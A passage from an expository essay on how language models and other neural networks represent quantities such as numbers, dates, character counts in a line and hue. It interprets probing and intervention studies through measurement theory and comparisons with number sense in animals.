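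Models that read one digit at a time necessarily have digit states. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found these states arranged in circles in the deeper layers of Gemma. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead found 0 and 9 far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, which suggests a line or an open curve. They relied partly on a low-dimensional map of the activations, which can distort long distances. The last layer also mostly reflects the digit that the model is about to write.

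Wen and colleagues also studied carrying. Suppose the model is adding 128, 347 and 256 and is about to write the hundreds digit. The tens and units columns add up to 28 + 47 + 56 = 131, or 1.31 hundreds, so the carry is 1. They found that the activations reflect the value 1.31 and not only the carry. For example, states for 0.9 were closer to those for a carry of 1 than states for 0.1 were. Errors were most common when the value was near a whole number. Their fitted noise model implies an error rate of about 16% at 1.05, 2% at 1.1 and almost zero at 1.5.

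They also pushed activations from one carry towards the next, which changed the digit the model favoured. Activations near the boundary switched after a smaller push than those far from it. So a model that writes separate digits can also hold a continuous quantity, and the intervention is evidence that this quantity is ordered. This may apply to larger models, since *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes most addition errors in Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to either misaligned columns or borderline carries.

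### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that models have a general method for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and found that a few hundred neurons in each of the later layers account for most of the models' arithmetic performance. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the most important neurons matched a simple rule. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. For 226 − 68, the subtraction neuron and a rule for results ending in 8 would together leave only 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could narrow the choice to 158.

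To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems generally fell less. They call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

On this account, the neurons for ranges preserve order only coarsely, and the neurons for remainders preserve positions on a circle. The steps between consecutive numbers need not be equal, because the rules that separate 150 from 151 may be unrelated to those that separate 350 from 351.

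The helix and the rules can describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of the helix's waves and kept about 75% of the performance. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 2 will look as if it follows a rule about even numbers. Similarly, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama each follow a simple pattern, but together they indicate a position on a circle. The two accounts therefore differ mostly on how the neurons work together, and the states of the numbers could have the same geometry under either.

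For numbers from 0 to 99, the geometry supports addition modulo 100 with a fixed unit, and the line adds order and roughly even spacing. Together, these properties come close to an absolute scale, which in some models extends to 999. The interventions show that later layers can recover the right number from a state that the formula predicts, and GPT-J's errors of ten suggest that the circles matter for its answers. But the interventions don't show that the models use equal steps along the line. None of these studies of numbers tried to identify a scale type, so these conclusions again come from applying measurement theory to their results.

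## Sizes and dates on a line: even or logarithmic spacing

A line with numbers in the right order can space them evenly or logarithmically. An ordinal scale can't distinguish the two, because log n rises whenever n does, but comparing the gaps between numbers can. On an even scale, the gap between 10 and 12 is twice the gap between 1 and 2. On a logarithmic scale, gaps depend on ratios, so the gap between 1 and 2 is 0.30 (in base 10) and the gap between 10 and 12 is only 0.08. A single reliable comparison of these two gaps would rule out one of the scales.

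### The dispute about brains

Neuroscientists and psychologists debated even versus logarithmic spacing long before anyone studied it in language models. The debate starts from *Weber's law*, which holds that the smallest difference a person or animal can notice in a quantity is proportional to its size. Someone who can just tell 12 dots from 10 needs about 120 dots to tell them from 100. The proportion, here 0.2, is the *Weber fraction*.

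Stanislas Dehaene explains the law with a logarithmic mental number line on which every number is equally blurred. Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman explain it with an even line on which larger numbers are blurrier, in proportion to their size. Write w for the Weber fraction and r for the ratio of the larger number to the smaller. How easily one can tell two numbers apart is the distance between them divided by their combined noise, which gives

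- ln r / (w√2) on the logarithmic line,
- (r − 1) / (w√(r² + 1)) on the even line.

Both formulas depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, so both accounts predict that 100 and 120 are as hard to tell apart as 10 and 12. The predicted accuracies are also nearly the same. With w = 0.2, both give 74% for 10 against 12 and about 99% for 10 against 20. Errors in telling numbers apart therefore can't show which account is correct. *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, a study of decision-making in rats, describes the same two explanations and reports that its data could not distinguish them.

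In 2003 Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller published an analysis of recordings from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were comparing displays of dots. Each neuron fired most for one number of dots and less for numbers further away. The neurons' response curves were lopsided when plotted against the number of dots, with a longer tail towards larger numbers, but roughly symmetrical and equally wide when plotted against its logarithm. Nieder and Miller concluded that the brain represents number on a compressed scale.

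But noise that grows with size also makes the curves lopsided. If a neuron fires when the animal's internal estimate is close to 4, five dots will trigger it more often than three dots on the even line, because estimates of five vary more (about one and a half times as often if w = 0.2). Later recordings are similarly ambiguous. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* reports that neurons separated numbers most uniformly, per unit of distance, on a logarithmic scale, but the formula for the even line predicts nearly the same pattern. Other neurons fire more, or less, as number increases. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, 28 of 31 such neurons varied significantly with both the number and its logarithm.

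A task that depends on the size of differences could separate the accounts. Halfway between 1 and 100 is 50.5 on an even line and 10 on a logarithmic one. In 2001 Elizabeth Brannon and colleagues, including Gallistel, trained pigeons on a task that seemed to require subtraction and concluded that the pigeons' number line was even. Dehaene replied that a logarithmic code could produce the same choices. *More linear than log?* reports three experiments in which children aged three to five showed where a set of objects belonged on a line. Even spacing generally fit their answers better, though not on every measure. These tasks are better suited to the question, but their results also depend on how the animal or child turns an internal value into a response.

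### Compressed distances in language models

With a language model, researchers can measure the distances between number states directly. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, had six models copy numbers from groups centred near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They projected the activations onto the direction in which the activations varied most, and measured the factor by which the gap between successive groups grew. This factor would be 10 on an even scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps would be equal.

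The growth factors ranged from 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 for a small Llama 3.2 model, all far closer to 1 than to 10. In five of the six models, the numbers were also in nearly perfect order. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where the rank correlation was only 0.41, so its growth factor of 1.14 means little.

The number of digits could explain much of this. A number's digit count is its base-10 logarithm, rounded down, plus one. With groups centred near powers of ten, a model that encoded only how many digits a number has would score almost exactly 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a control with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia, the strings also lay in order of length, with a growth factor of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. But the main direction explained about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letters (31% against 16%), so length is probably not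 the full explanation.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, made a finer comparison, and published the hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting any data. The study covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, along with durations and distances, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For all 325 pairs of numbers, Cacioli fitted the distance d between their activations with three formulas:

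- d = a + b |n₁ − n₂| (even),
- d = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂| (logarithmic),
- d = a + b |n₁^β − n₂^β| (a power law).

In the layers where the logarithmic formula fit Llama's numbers best, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14 to 32% for the even formula. The logarithmic formula beat the even one in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer. For numbers, the best-fitting power law had an exponent β of about 0.01, which makes it nearly logarithmic. For durations, a power law often fit slightly better than the logarithmic formula. Cacioli also estimated that size explained 55 to 63% of the variation in number distances and digit count only 8 to 15%, which is the best available evidence that the distances don't just reflect digit count.

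The fit doesn't show that the numbers lie on a straight line. On a straight line, the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 would add up to the distance from 1 to 3. They add up to more than that if the constant a is above zero, as it would be if any two different numbers were at least some minimum distance apart. Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed roughly logarithmically, and acknowledges that other smooth compressions would give similar results.

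### How a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic curve

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained their probes to predict log₂ x, not x. The title seems to contradict the findings above, but "linearly" means that a linear probe can read the value. If a linear probe can read log₂ x, equal steps along its direction correspond to equal ratios, as on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli instead presents the result as evidence for even spacing, and reconciles it with compression by pointing out that a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

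Their high scores are also weak evidence of how numbers of the same length are spaced. The numbers had two to ten digits, with equally many of each length. If numbers of each length are spread evenly, digit count alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in their logarithms. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions bunched together by length. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely, but in every layer of every model, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the right number.

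Even a probe that predicts n itself can succeed when the distances are logarithmic. Suppose the state for each number from 1 to 100 has the two coordinates

(log₁₀ n, n/1000).

The second coordinate is so small that it hardly affects distances. The states for 1 and 2 are 0.30 apart and those for 10 and 12 are 0.08 apart, as on a logarithmic scale. Yet a linear probe can recover n exactly by using only the second coordinate and multiplying it by 1,000. In a real network, other information would make such a small coordinate harder to read, but one set of activations can contain both a logarithmic and an even scale.

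This may be why AlQuabeh and colleagues got different answers from different methods. When they used the direction that best predicted the number instead of the one with the most variation, Mistral's growth factor rose from 1.05 to about 15, although the higher estimate was very uncertain. They argue that a trained probe distorts the spacing. The probe might also have found a weaker direction on which the spacing really is more even. Something similar could explain why GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 fit an even line so well.

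The next layer can also stretch the weaker coordinate. If its weights multiply n/1000 by 1,000, the gap from 10 to 12 becomes larger than the gap from 1 to 2. So for a curved set of states, unlike points on a straight line, whether the spacing is even or logarithmic depends on the metric. To find out which spacing the network uses, one has to look at what it does with the states.

### Does the spacing affect comparisons?

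Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when they were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. In Mistral, the absolute difference predicted accuracy better than the ratio did. But Mistral scored 50% even on plain numerals, because it favoured one answer position, so its errors are weak evidence of how it spaces quantities. Llama's errors follow the ratio, but as the dispute about brains showed, even spacing would produce the same pattern if the noise grew in proportion to the quantity.

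*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found a similar gap between states and answers. When models of seven to eight billion parameters compared numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, they answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time, but probes could tell which number was larger more than 90% of the time. The probes for size were too noisy to order two numbers that differed by less than about 15%. In Mistral, a direction fitted to both notations predicted the logarithm almost perfectly. A direction fitted only to ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² = 0.56), and one fitted only to scientific notation did even worse on decimals (R² = 0.34). So the states contain a common scale for both notations, but a probe trained on one notation doesn't necessarily find it.

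In Cacioli's study, the contrast between geometry and performance was sharpest for durations and distances. Their geometry was as compressed as that of numbers, but both models did no better than chance at comparing them. Cacioli takes this as evidence that orderly geometry doesn't guarantee competence. But the items mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours", and the models' states were less alike for equal amounts in different units than for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened but didn't run that version, so the models may have failed because they had to convert units.

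*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) makes that explanation more plausible. It tested newer models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the lengths were very different and badly when they were close. A length in text is a numeral times a unit, so its logarithm is the numeral's logarithm plus the unit's. This is the additive structure that conjoint measurement tests for, and the models followed it only roughly. When two metric lengths were within a factor of about 1.6, the exact difference in their logarithms explained 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences. Two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

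Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the activations. The answer changed as predicted more often when they replaced the parts that held the difference in numerals and the difference in units than when they replaced the parts that held the two total lengths. So the models can't be relying only on the positions of two lengths on one line, whatever its spacing.

To intervene on numbers, Cacioli moved the activation along the direction of increasing log size. In Llama's layer 5, where the geometry was weak, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as moving in a random direction. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. Cacioli ran this experiment as a follow-up because the models already answered the comparisons in the planned test almost perfectly.

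The layer 5 result is evidence that the direction matters, but not that its spacing is logarithmic. The layer 23 result is harder to interpret because Llama may have finished the comparison by then, as it had finished its calendar sums by layer 18. The direction is also uncertain, since Cacioli fitted it to 26 values in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

### Dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91, the year a historical figure died with 0.84, and the release date of a song, film or book with 0.89. More flexible probes were barely more accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark also set the activity of a single neuron that tracked release dates in a smaller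 Llama 2 model to different values, which could change the decade the model predicted.

A code with no spacing at all, like the layer with one neuron per month, can still give a high R². As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model could have a separate direction for each country, with the coordinates coming from the probe. It could likewise have a separate direction for each century. If deaths were spread evenly over 1,000 years, knowing only the century would give an R² of 0.99, well above the probe's 0.84.

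As with the twelve months, the problem is worst when the activations have more dimensions than there are values to fit. Cacioli's probe for log size fitted all 26 numbers perfectly in every layer, but a probe for the numbers themselves could probably have fitted them just as well.

Holding out whole blocks of values is a better test, as it was for months. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error of each prediction as the share of other items that lay closer to the true position than the prediction did, so random guessing scores 0.5. Leaving out a century raised the average error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a country raised the error for places from 0.071 to 0.164, and the probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. These results are evidence against unordered labels, especially for time. But neighbouring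 centuries might share some directions, which would let a probe fill in a missing century even if the model did not space centuries equally.

Testing the spacing requires comparing the year with alternative targets. For example, four people who died in 1025, 1525, 1925 and 2015 died 1,000, 500, 100 and 10 years before 2025.

| Target | Gap from 1025 to 1525 | Gap from 1525 to 1925 | Gap from 1925 to 2015 |
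|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 500 | 400 | 90 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log₁₀ of years ago | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

All three targets preserve the order of the dates but differ in which gap is largest. A researcher could fit each target using the same few directions and compare the predictions for centuries left out of the fit. Restricting the number of directions matters because, as in the example with two coordinates, a large enough space may contain several scales at once. Twentieth-century dates alone would not distinguish the logarithm of the calendar year from even spacing, because between 1900 and 2000 the two differ by less than a year.

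When Gurnee and Tegmark limited the probes to the main directions of variation, adding directions improved the order of the predictions much faster than their values. They conclude that converting the model's own coordinates into years or degrees requires the extra directions. If so, the main directions preserve order better than equal differences. GPT-2's curve for the years of the twentieth century also had nearly perfect order but uneven spacing.

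Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years were, for every pair from 1525 to 2524. They then compared three predictors of the ratings: the difference between the logarithms of the years, the number of digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other, and the difference between the years on a logarithmic scale of distance from 2025. The last predicted the ratings best in most models. On that scale, 2015 and 2005 are as far apart as 1925 and 1825, because in both pairs one year is twice as far from 2025 as the other.

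Probes on the same task gave more mixed results. In larger Llama models, the ordinary logarithm and the distance from 2025 were about equally readable in the final layers. In Qwen models, the distance from 2025 became easier to read in later layers, while the ordinary logarithm became harder. This suggests that a model's scale for years can change from layer to layer. But a request to rate similarity may itself cause the model to draw on recent history, and the same model might space calendar years evenly when working out someone's age.

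### Pushing a birth year along a line

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports the clearest interventions on dates. It defines a *monotonic representation* as one in which states lie along a single direction, with larger values further along it. The definition allows any spacing between values, so in measurement theory it describes an ordinal scale.

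They found directions that predicted birth years in Llama 2 13B and pushed the activation for a person's name along them. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, four equal pushes along the direction that worked best changed the model's answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, in steps of 27, 28, 11 and 44 years. Over 100 people, the average rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.84. The model's answers about populations changed less regularly. For the German town of Zittau, the answer rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

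Heinzerling and Inui describe this pattern of jumps and plateaus as monotonic but not linear. The jumps don't prove that the states are unevenly spaced, because later layers may favour numbers that are common in text. As with the ring of months, a test of equal steps would apply the same push from different starting points, such as people born in different centuries. The direction is also not specific to birth years, since pushing along it moved the model's answers about death years almost as regularly, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, because people born later usually die later, but Heinzerling and Inui suggest that part of it comes from a general direction for larger numbers.

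A steering experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for sums. Pushing Mistral's state towards larger numbers increased its answer in up to 73% of cases, but they counted any increase as a success. In one example, Mistral's answer to 2,936 + 3,519 was 12,515 instead of 6,455.

A patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that Mistral doesn't use the size it has encoded to do the addition. As Mistral reads 5678 digit by digit, a probe can recover the value of the digits read so far, which is 567 at the digit 7. They replaced the state at that digit with the state at the same place in 9999, where the value so far is 999. If addition used that value, the answer should have changed by thousands, but it rose by 20, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

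For numbers, the geometry supports order and, under ordinary distances, something close to a log-interval scale, on which equal ratios have equal gaps. For dates and places, it supports order and rough relative position, but not yet an interval scale. The interventions support only an ordinal scale for numbers and dates, because they show that pushing the activations further tends to produce a larger or later answer, but not that equal pushes have equal effects. The papers report the compressed distances and monotonic effects, while the scale types come from applying measurement theory to those findings.

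## Character counts in a line of text

A word fits on a line if it is no longer than the remaining space. To follow this rule in text with lines of a fixed width, a language model has to subtract the number of characters already on the line from that width, so it needs differences as well as order. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

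The task is harder for the model than for a person, who can see the edge of the page. The model receives tokens that are not labelled with their lengths, and it has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last one has reached 42 after "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit on the current one.

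Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku was predicting the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

### A curve with ripples

They averaged Haiku's early activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. In the first three, the averages lie on a curve that looks like a helix, and in the other three they form a more complicated twist.

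The curve also has ripples. Nearby counts have similar activations, counts somewhat further apart have activations that point in opposing directions, and counts further apart still have slightly similar ones. These ripples come from fitting the curve into few dimensions, whereas numbers ten apart are close on the number helix because they share a last digit. With 150 dimensions, every count could resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. Reducing that pattern to six dimensions keeps its slow waves and removes its fast ones, which leaves ripples on both sides of each peak. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripples from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest.

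They also used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, as do the response curves of the monkey neurons tuned to number.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, though Gurnee and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the counts lie on a line. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, that R² would correspond to a typical error of about 5.3 characters. A second kind of probe, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical error of 5.

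### How the model counts

*Attention heads* do most of the counting. Each head gathers information from earlier positions in the text. It gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to one.

The later version of the study, by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a simple counter made from a single attention head. Every token since the last line break gets the same small share of attention, say 0.02, and the line break gets the rest. Each token has an arrow in one fixed direction, with a length equal to its number of characters, and the line break has none. The head multiplies each arrow by the token's share and adds the results, so tokens of 3, 5 and 4 characters produce an arrow of length 0.02 × (3 + 5 + 4) = 0.24. Joining two stretches of text adds their arrows, just as laying rods end to end adds their lengths. With a share of 0.02, the counter works for up to 50 tokens, because 50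 shares use up all the attention.

Haiku's own heads use a cruder method. At the start of a line, a head attends only to the line break, and after a few tokens it spreads its attention over the most recent ones. In effect, it multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjusts this estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads make this shift in attention at different points in the line. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in that layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

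### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at the line breaks, on a second curve much like the first. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and an earlier activation by another. The more closely the two results align, as measured by their dot product, the more attention the earlier position gets.

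Two circles show how this can detect a difference. Put the count c at angle ωc on one circle and the width w at angle ωw on the other. Suppose the head's matrices lay the first circle over the second and turn it forward by ωe. The dot product is then

cos(ω(w − c − e)),

which is largest when exactly e characters remain, whatever the width. If count and width were each stored on a line through zero, the dot product would be proportional to c × w. That keeps growing along the line and has no peak to mark the approaching edge.

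A single circle distinguishes nearby character counts poorly. If it turns once every 150 characters, a difference of five characters lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.98. On a wave five times as fast, the same difference lowers it to 0.5. The extra twists in the curve therefore make the comparison more precise, as the extra circles did for the small networks that add.

The measurements fit this account. Before the head's matrices act, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1, and each count is paired with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Because the head's dot products determine which counts and widths match, they also determine which metric to use, at least for this comparison.

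A single boundary head's output is about the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17, so one head is not enough to determine how many remain. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets. Their summed outputs represent the possible numbers of characters remaining as evenly spaced points on a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of the variation.

Towards the end of the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this boundary from averages and tested it on real text. Given one position that should have a line break and one that shouldn't, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model can't always guess the next word.

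This last step uses only the order of the quantities, while the subtraction before it also uses the differences between them. Together, the two steps determine whether c plus the word's length exceeds w. Conjoint measurement tests for this kind of additive structure, under which a ten-character word at count 40 should have the same effect as a six-character word at count 44.

### Changing the count

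When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional count subspace from one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they then replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They got a similar result by editing the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining.

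The count therefore affects the decision, and the matrices of the boundary heads show how. The count is closer to Gallistel and King's functioning homomorphism than the ring of months in Llama, which Llama doesn't seem to use for adding. But the swap used only one example with one line width. If the next word needs ten characters, the model should switch to predicting a line break at a count of about 40 when the width is 50, 70 when it is 80, and 110 when it is 120. Finding these thresholds would be direct evidence that the model treats equal differences between width and count equally.

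### Even or compressed?

A boundary head applies the same matrices on every line, so it works like a step operator that pairs each count with the width e characters larger. On a logarithmic scale, a fixed shift would instead multiply the count by a constant. A head that responded when 5 characters were left on a 50-character line would then respond when 15 were left on a 150-character line, so its response would be a poor guide to whether the next word fits.

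Gurnee and colleagues summarise each head by an average offset, which could hide some drift of this kind. But other evidence suggests the spacing is not far from even. They fitted the curve with regular waves, for which a fixed shift works equally well at every count. The waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which give the best possible fit. Some of the shortfall comes from the widening ranges, so there is probably mild compression.

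The widening could also occur without compression. If each token adds an independent error to the count, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens. It would be about 3.2 times as large after 100 characters as after 10, whereas under Weber's law it would be ten times as large. These possibilities can't be told apart from the overall error of 5 characters, but they could be from separate errors for low and high counts.

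An error of 5 characters is large when one character can determine whether a word fits. The count becomes more precise in each of the first four layers, so the model may have a better estimate by the time it compares lengths. Differences at high counts are still approximate, and the early layers probably have difficulty distinguishing a width of 140 from one of 141.

### Where counting starts

The subtraction requires the count and the width to start from the same place, normally the line break, but it does not require a true zero. If both started from 7 instead of 0, the characters remaining would be the same.

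Gurnee and colleagues found a way to interfere with that starting point. In git diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, some of the heads that usually attend to the previous line break attend instead to the characters @@, which mark a place where a reader might want to restart the count. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, stopped the model from predicting the line break, to which it had previously assigned a probability of 0.79.

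They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. A few, including >>, }}, || and @@, disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these are common in code or mark boundaries. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to do more damage. Haiku also made mistakes when asked which of two lines was shorter if one contained @@, and the errors depended on how much text came after it. This suggests that @@ can reset the count. The zero is real in the sense that counting starts there, but its position depends on the text.

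The number of characters remaining has a natural zero, which is a full line, and it must be in the same unit as the word length for the two to be compared. But deciding whether a word fits never requires the model to represent one remaining space as twice as long as another.

The best evidence on ratios comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen's *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words, and gave it random strings whose length it had to infer from earlier strings. Three attention heads compared the current position with the target length using aligned curves like Haiku's. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of two strings of 30 to 50 characters with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter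 length.

They then matched each target length in one kind of text with the most similar target length in another, such as words in a sentence with characters in a string. The matches lay close to a straight line, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97. Converting words to characters is a change of unit, which preserves ratios, only if that line passes through zero. The r² can be high whether or not it does. The heads might also be tracking tokens in every task, in which case the conversion rate would reflect how many tokens a word or a string takes up.

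### Other models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped web text at 150 characters and, at each layer, fitted a linear probe for the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
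| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12 to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth, ordered curve. Three dimensions capture most of it, compared with six in Haiku, and the best layers come later. Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, since the largest GPT-2 got 19.7% right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in the training text are responsible. A probe can read the count about equally well from the two Pythia models, yet one predicts far more line breaks than the other, so the probe reveals little about how a model uses the count.

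The online version, published by T-Tech, where both researchers work, reports that the curve turns once every 154 to 155 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This period probably comes from the 150-character lines, because the principal components of a smooth curve tend to be waves that fit the range of the data, and three separately trained models are unlikely to have all learned the same period. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the same period in Llama using lines of the same width. When they extended the counts to 300, the fit of a helix fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18 because the curve did not make a second turn, as it would have if it were a repeating cycle like the last digit of a number.

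Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the curve. Removing the curve's three main dimensions raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained small additions to the model to move its activations closer to a target shape, without training on the line breaks themselves. For line widths up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 with an evenly spaced helix as the target, to 8.4 with an evenly spaced line, and to 9.0 with the model's own average positions, enlarged but with their original spacing.

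These results slightly favour even spacing, but Todd and colleagues did not try a logarithmic target. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere. The average error also does not measure the precision of the count well, because Llama occasionally raises it by predicting a break 40 to 100 characters too early, and has more chances to do so on a longer line.

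*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to break synthetic text at one fixed width. An ordered, one-dimensional curve for the count formed fairly abruptly, at the same time as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape, so the network came to depend on the curve as it formed. With only one width to learn, however, the network could succeed by recognising when the count was near a fixed limit, without comparing differences across widths.

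For Haiku, the geometry supports order and roughly equal differences, so it is close to an interval scale, though less precise at high counts. The boundary heads use those differences. The interventions show that the count affects line breaks, but not yet that equal changes have equal effects at different widths. Nothing so far establishes a ratio scale. Gurnee and colleagues describe the subtraction, but the conclusions about scale types come from applying measurement theory to their results.

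## Hue in image networks and heading in brains

The weekday ring seems to have no values between its seven days, so it can support equal steps only for whole days. Hue and compass heading have a value at every angle, so a turn of any size is meaningful and can be halved. These variables therefore allow a full test of a cyclic interval scale, including whether the zero moves while the differences stay the same, which weekdays and months could not reveal.

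### Turning the hues in a picture

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which runs from red at 0 degrees through green at 120 and blue at 240 back to red. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) re-rendered pictures with every hue rotated by a chosen angle and ran both versions through networks that classify images or detect objects. Sun then tested whether a step operator could turn the first picture's activation into the second's, which is the correct output for any chosen angle. The steps are equal in the formula that renders the colours, but Sun takes no position on whether they look equal to people.

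Such an operator can exist only if pictures that share an activation before the turn also share one after it. Suppose a layer records only whether an object is red, so that green and blue objects have the same activation. A turn of 120 degrees makes the blue object red and the green object blue, so the operator would have to map one activation to two different activations, which no function can do, however flexible it is. Rods meet the same condition, because adding the same rod to each of two equally long rods keeps their lengths equal.

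If merged pictures always stay merged, an operator exists for each turn, and these operators compose automatically because they follow what happens to the picture. As Sun points out, an experiment on composition therefore tests only how good the fitted operators are, not the rule itself.

The layer that detects red also illustrates Sun's distinction between reading an attribute and carrying its transformations. A probe could always read from this layer whether an object is red, but nothing in the layer determines what a turn would do. Even a layer that determines the hue exactly may not allow a linear operator. One of Sun's examples stores the hue h as the three numbers cos h, sin h and cos 2h. After a turn by Δ, the third number has to become

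cos(2h + 2Δ) = cos 2h cos 2Δ − sin 2h sin 2Δ,

and no weighted sum of the three numbers gives sin 2h for every hue. With sin 2h as a fourth number, the operator becomes an exact pair of rotations, one by Δ and the other by 2Δ.

To test whether merged pictures stay merged, Sun took the 1% of picture pairs with the closest network outputs and rotated the hues in both pictures. Depending on the network, between 25 and 46% of these pairs stayed within the same closeness threshold, compared with 1% by chance. Sun concludes that the condition holds approximately. This is a generous reading, since most pairs no longer met the threshold, though some may have only just missed it.

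### Waves around the colour wheel

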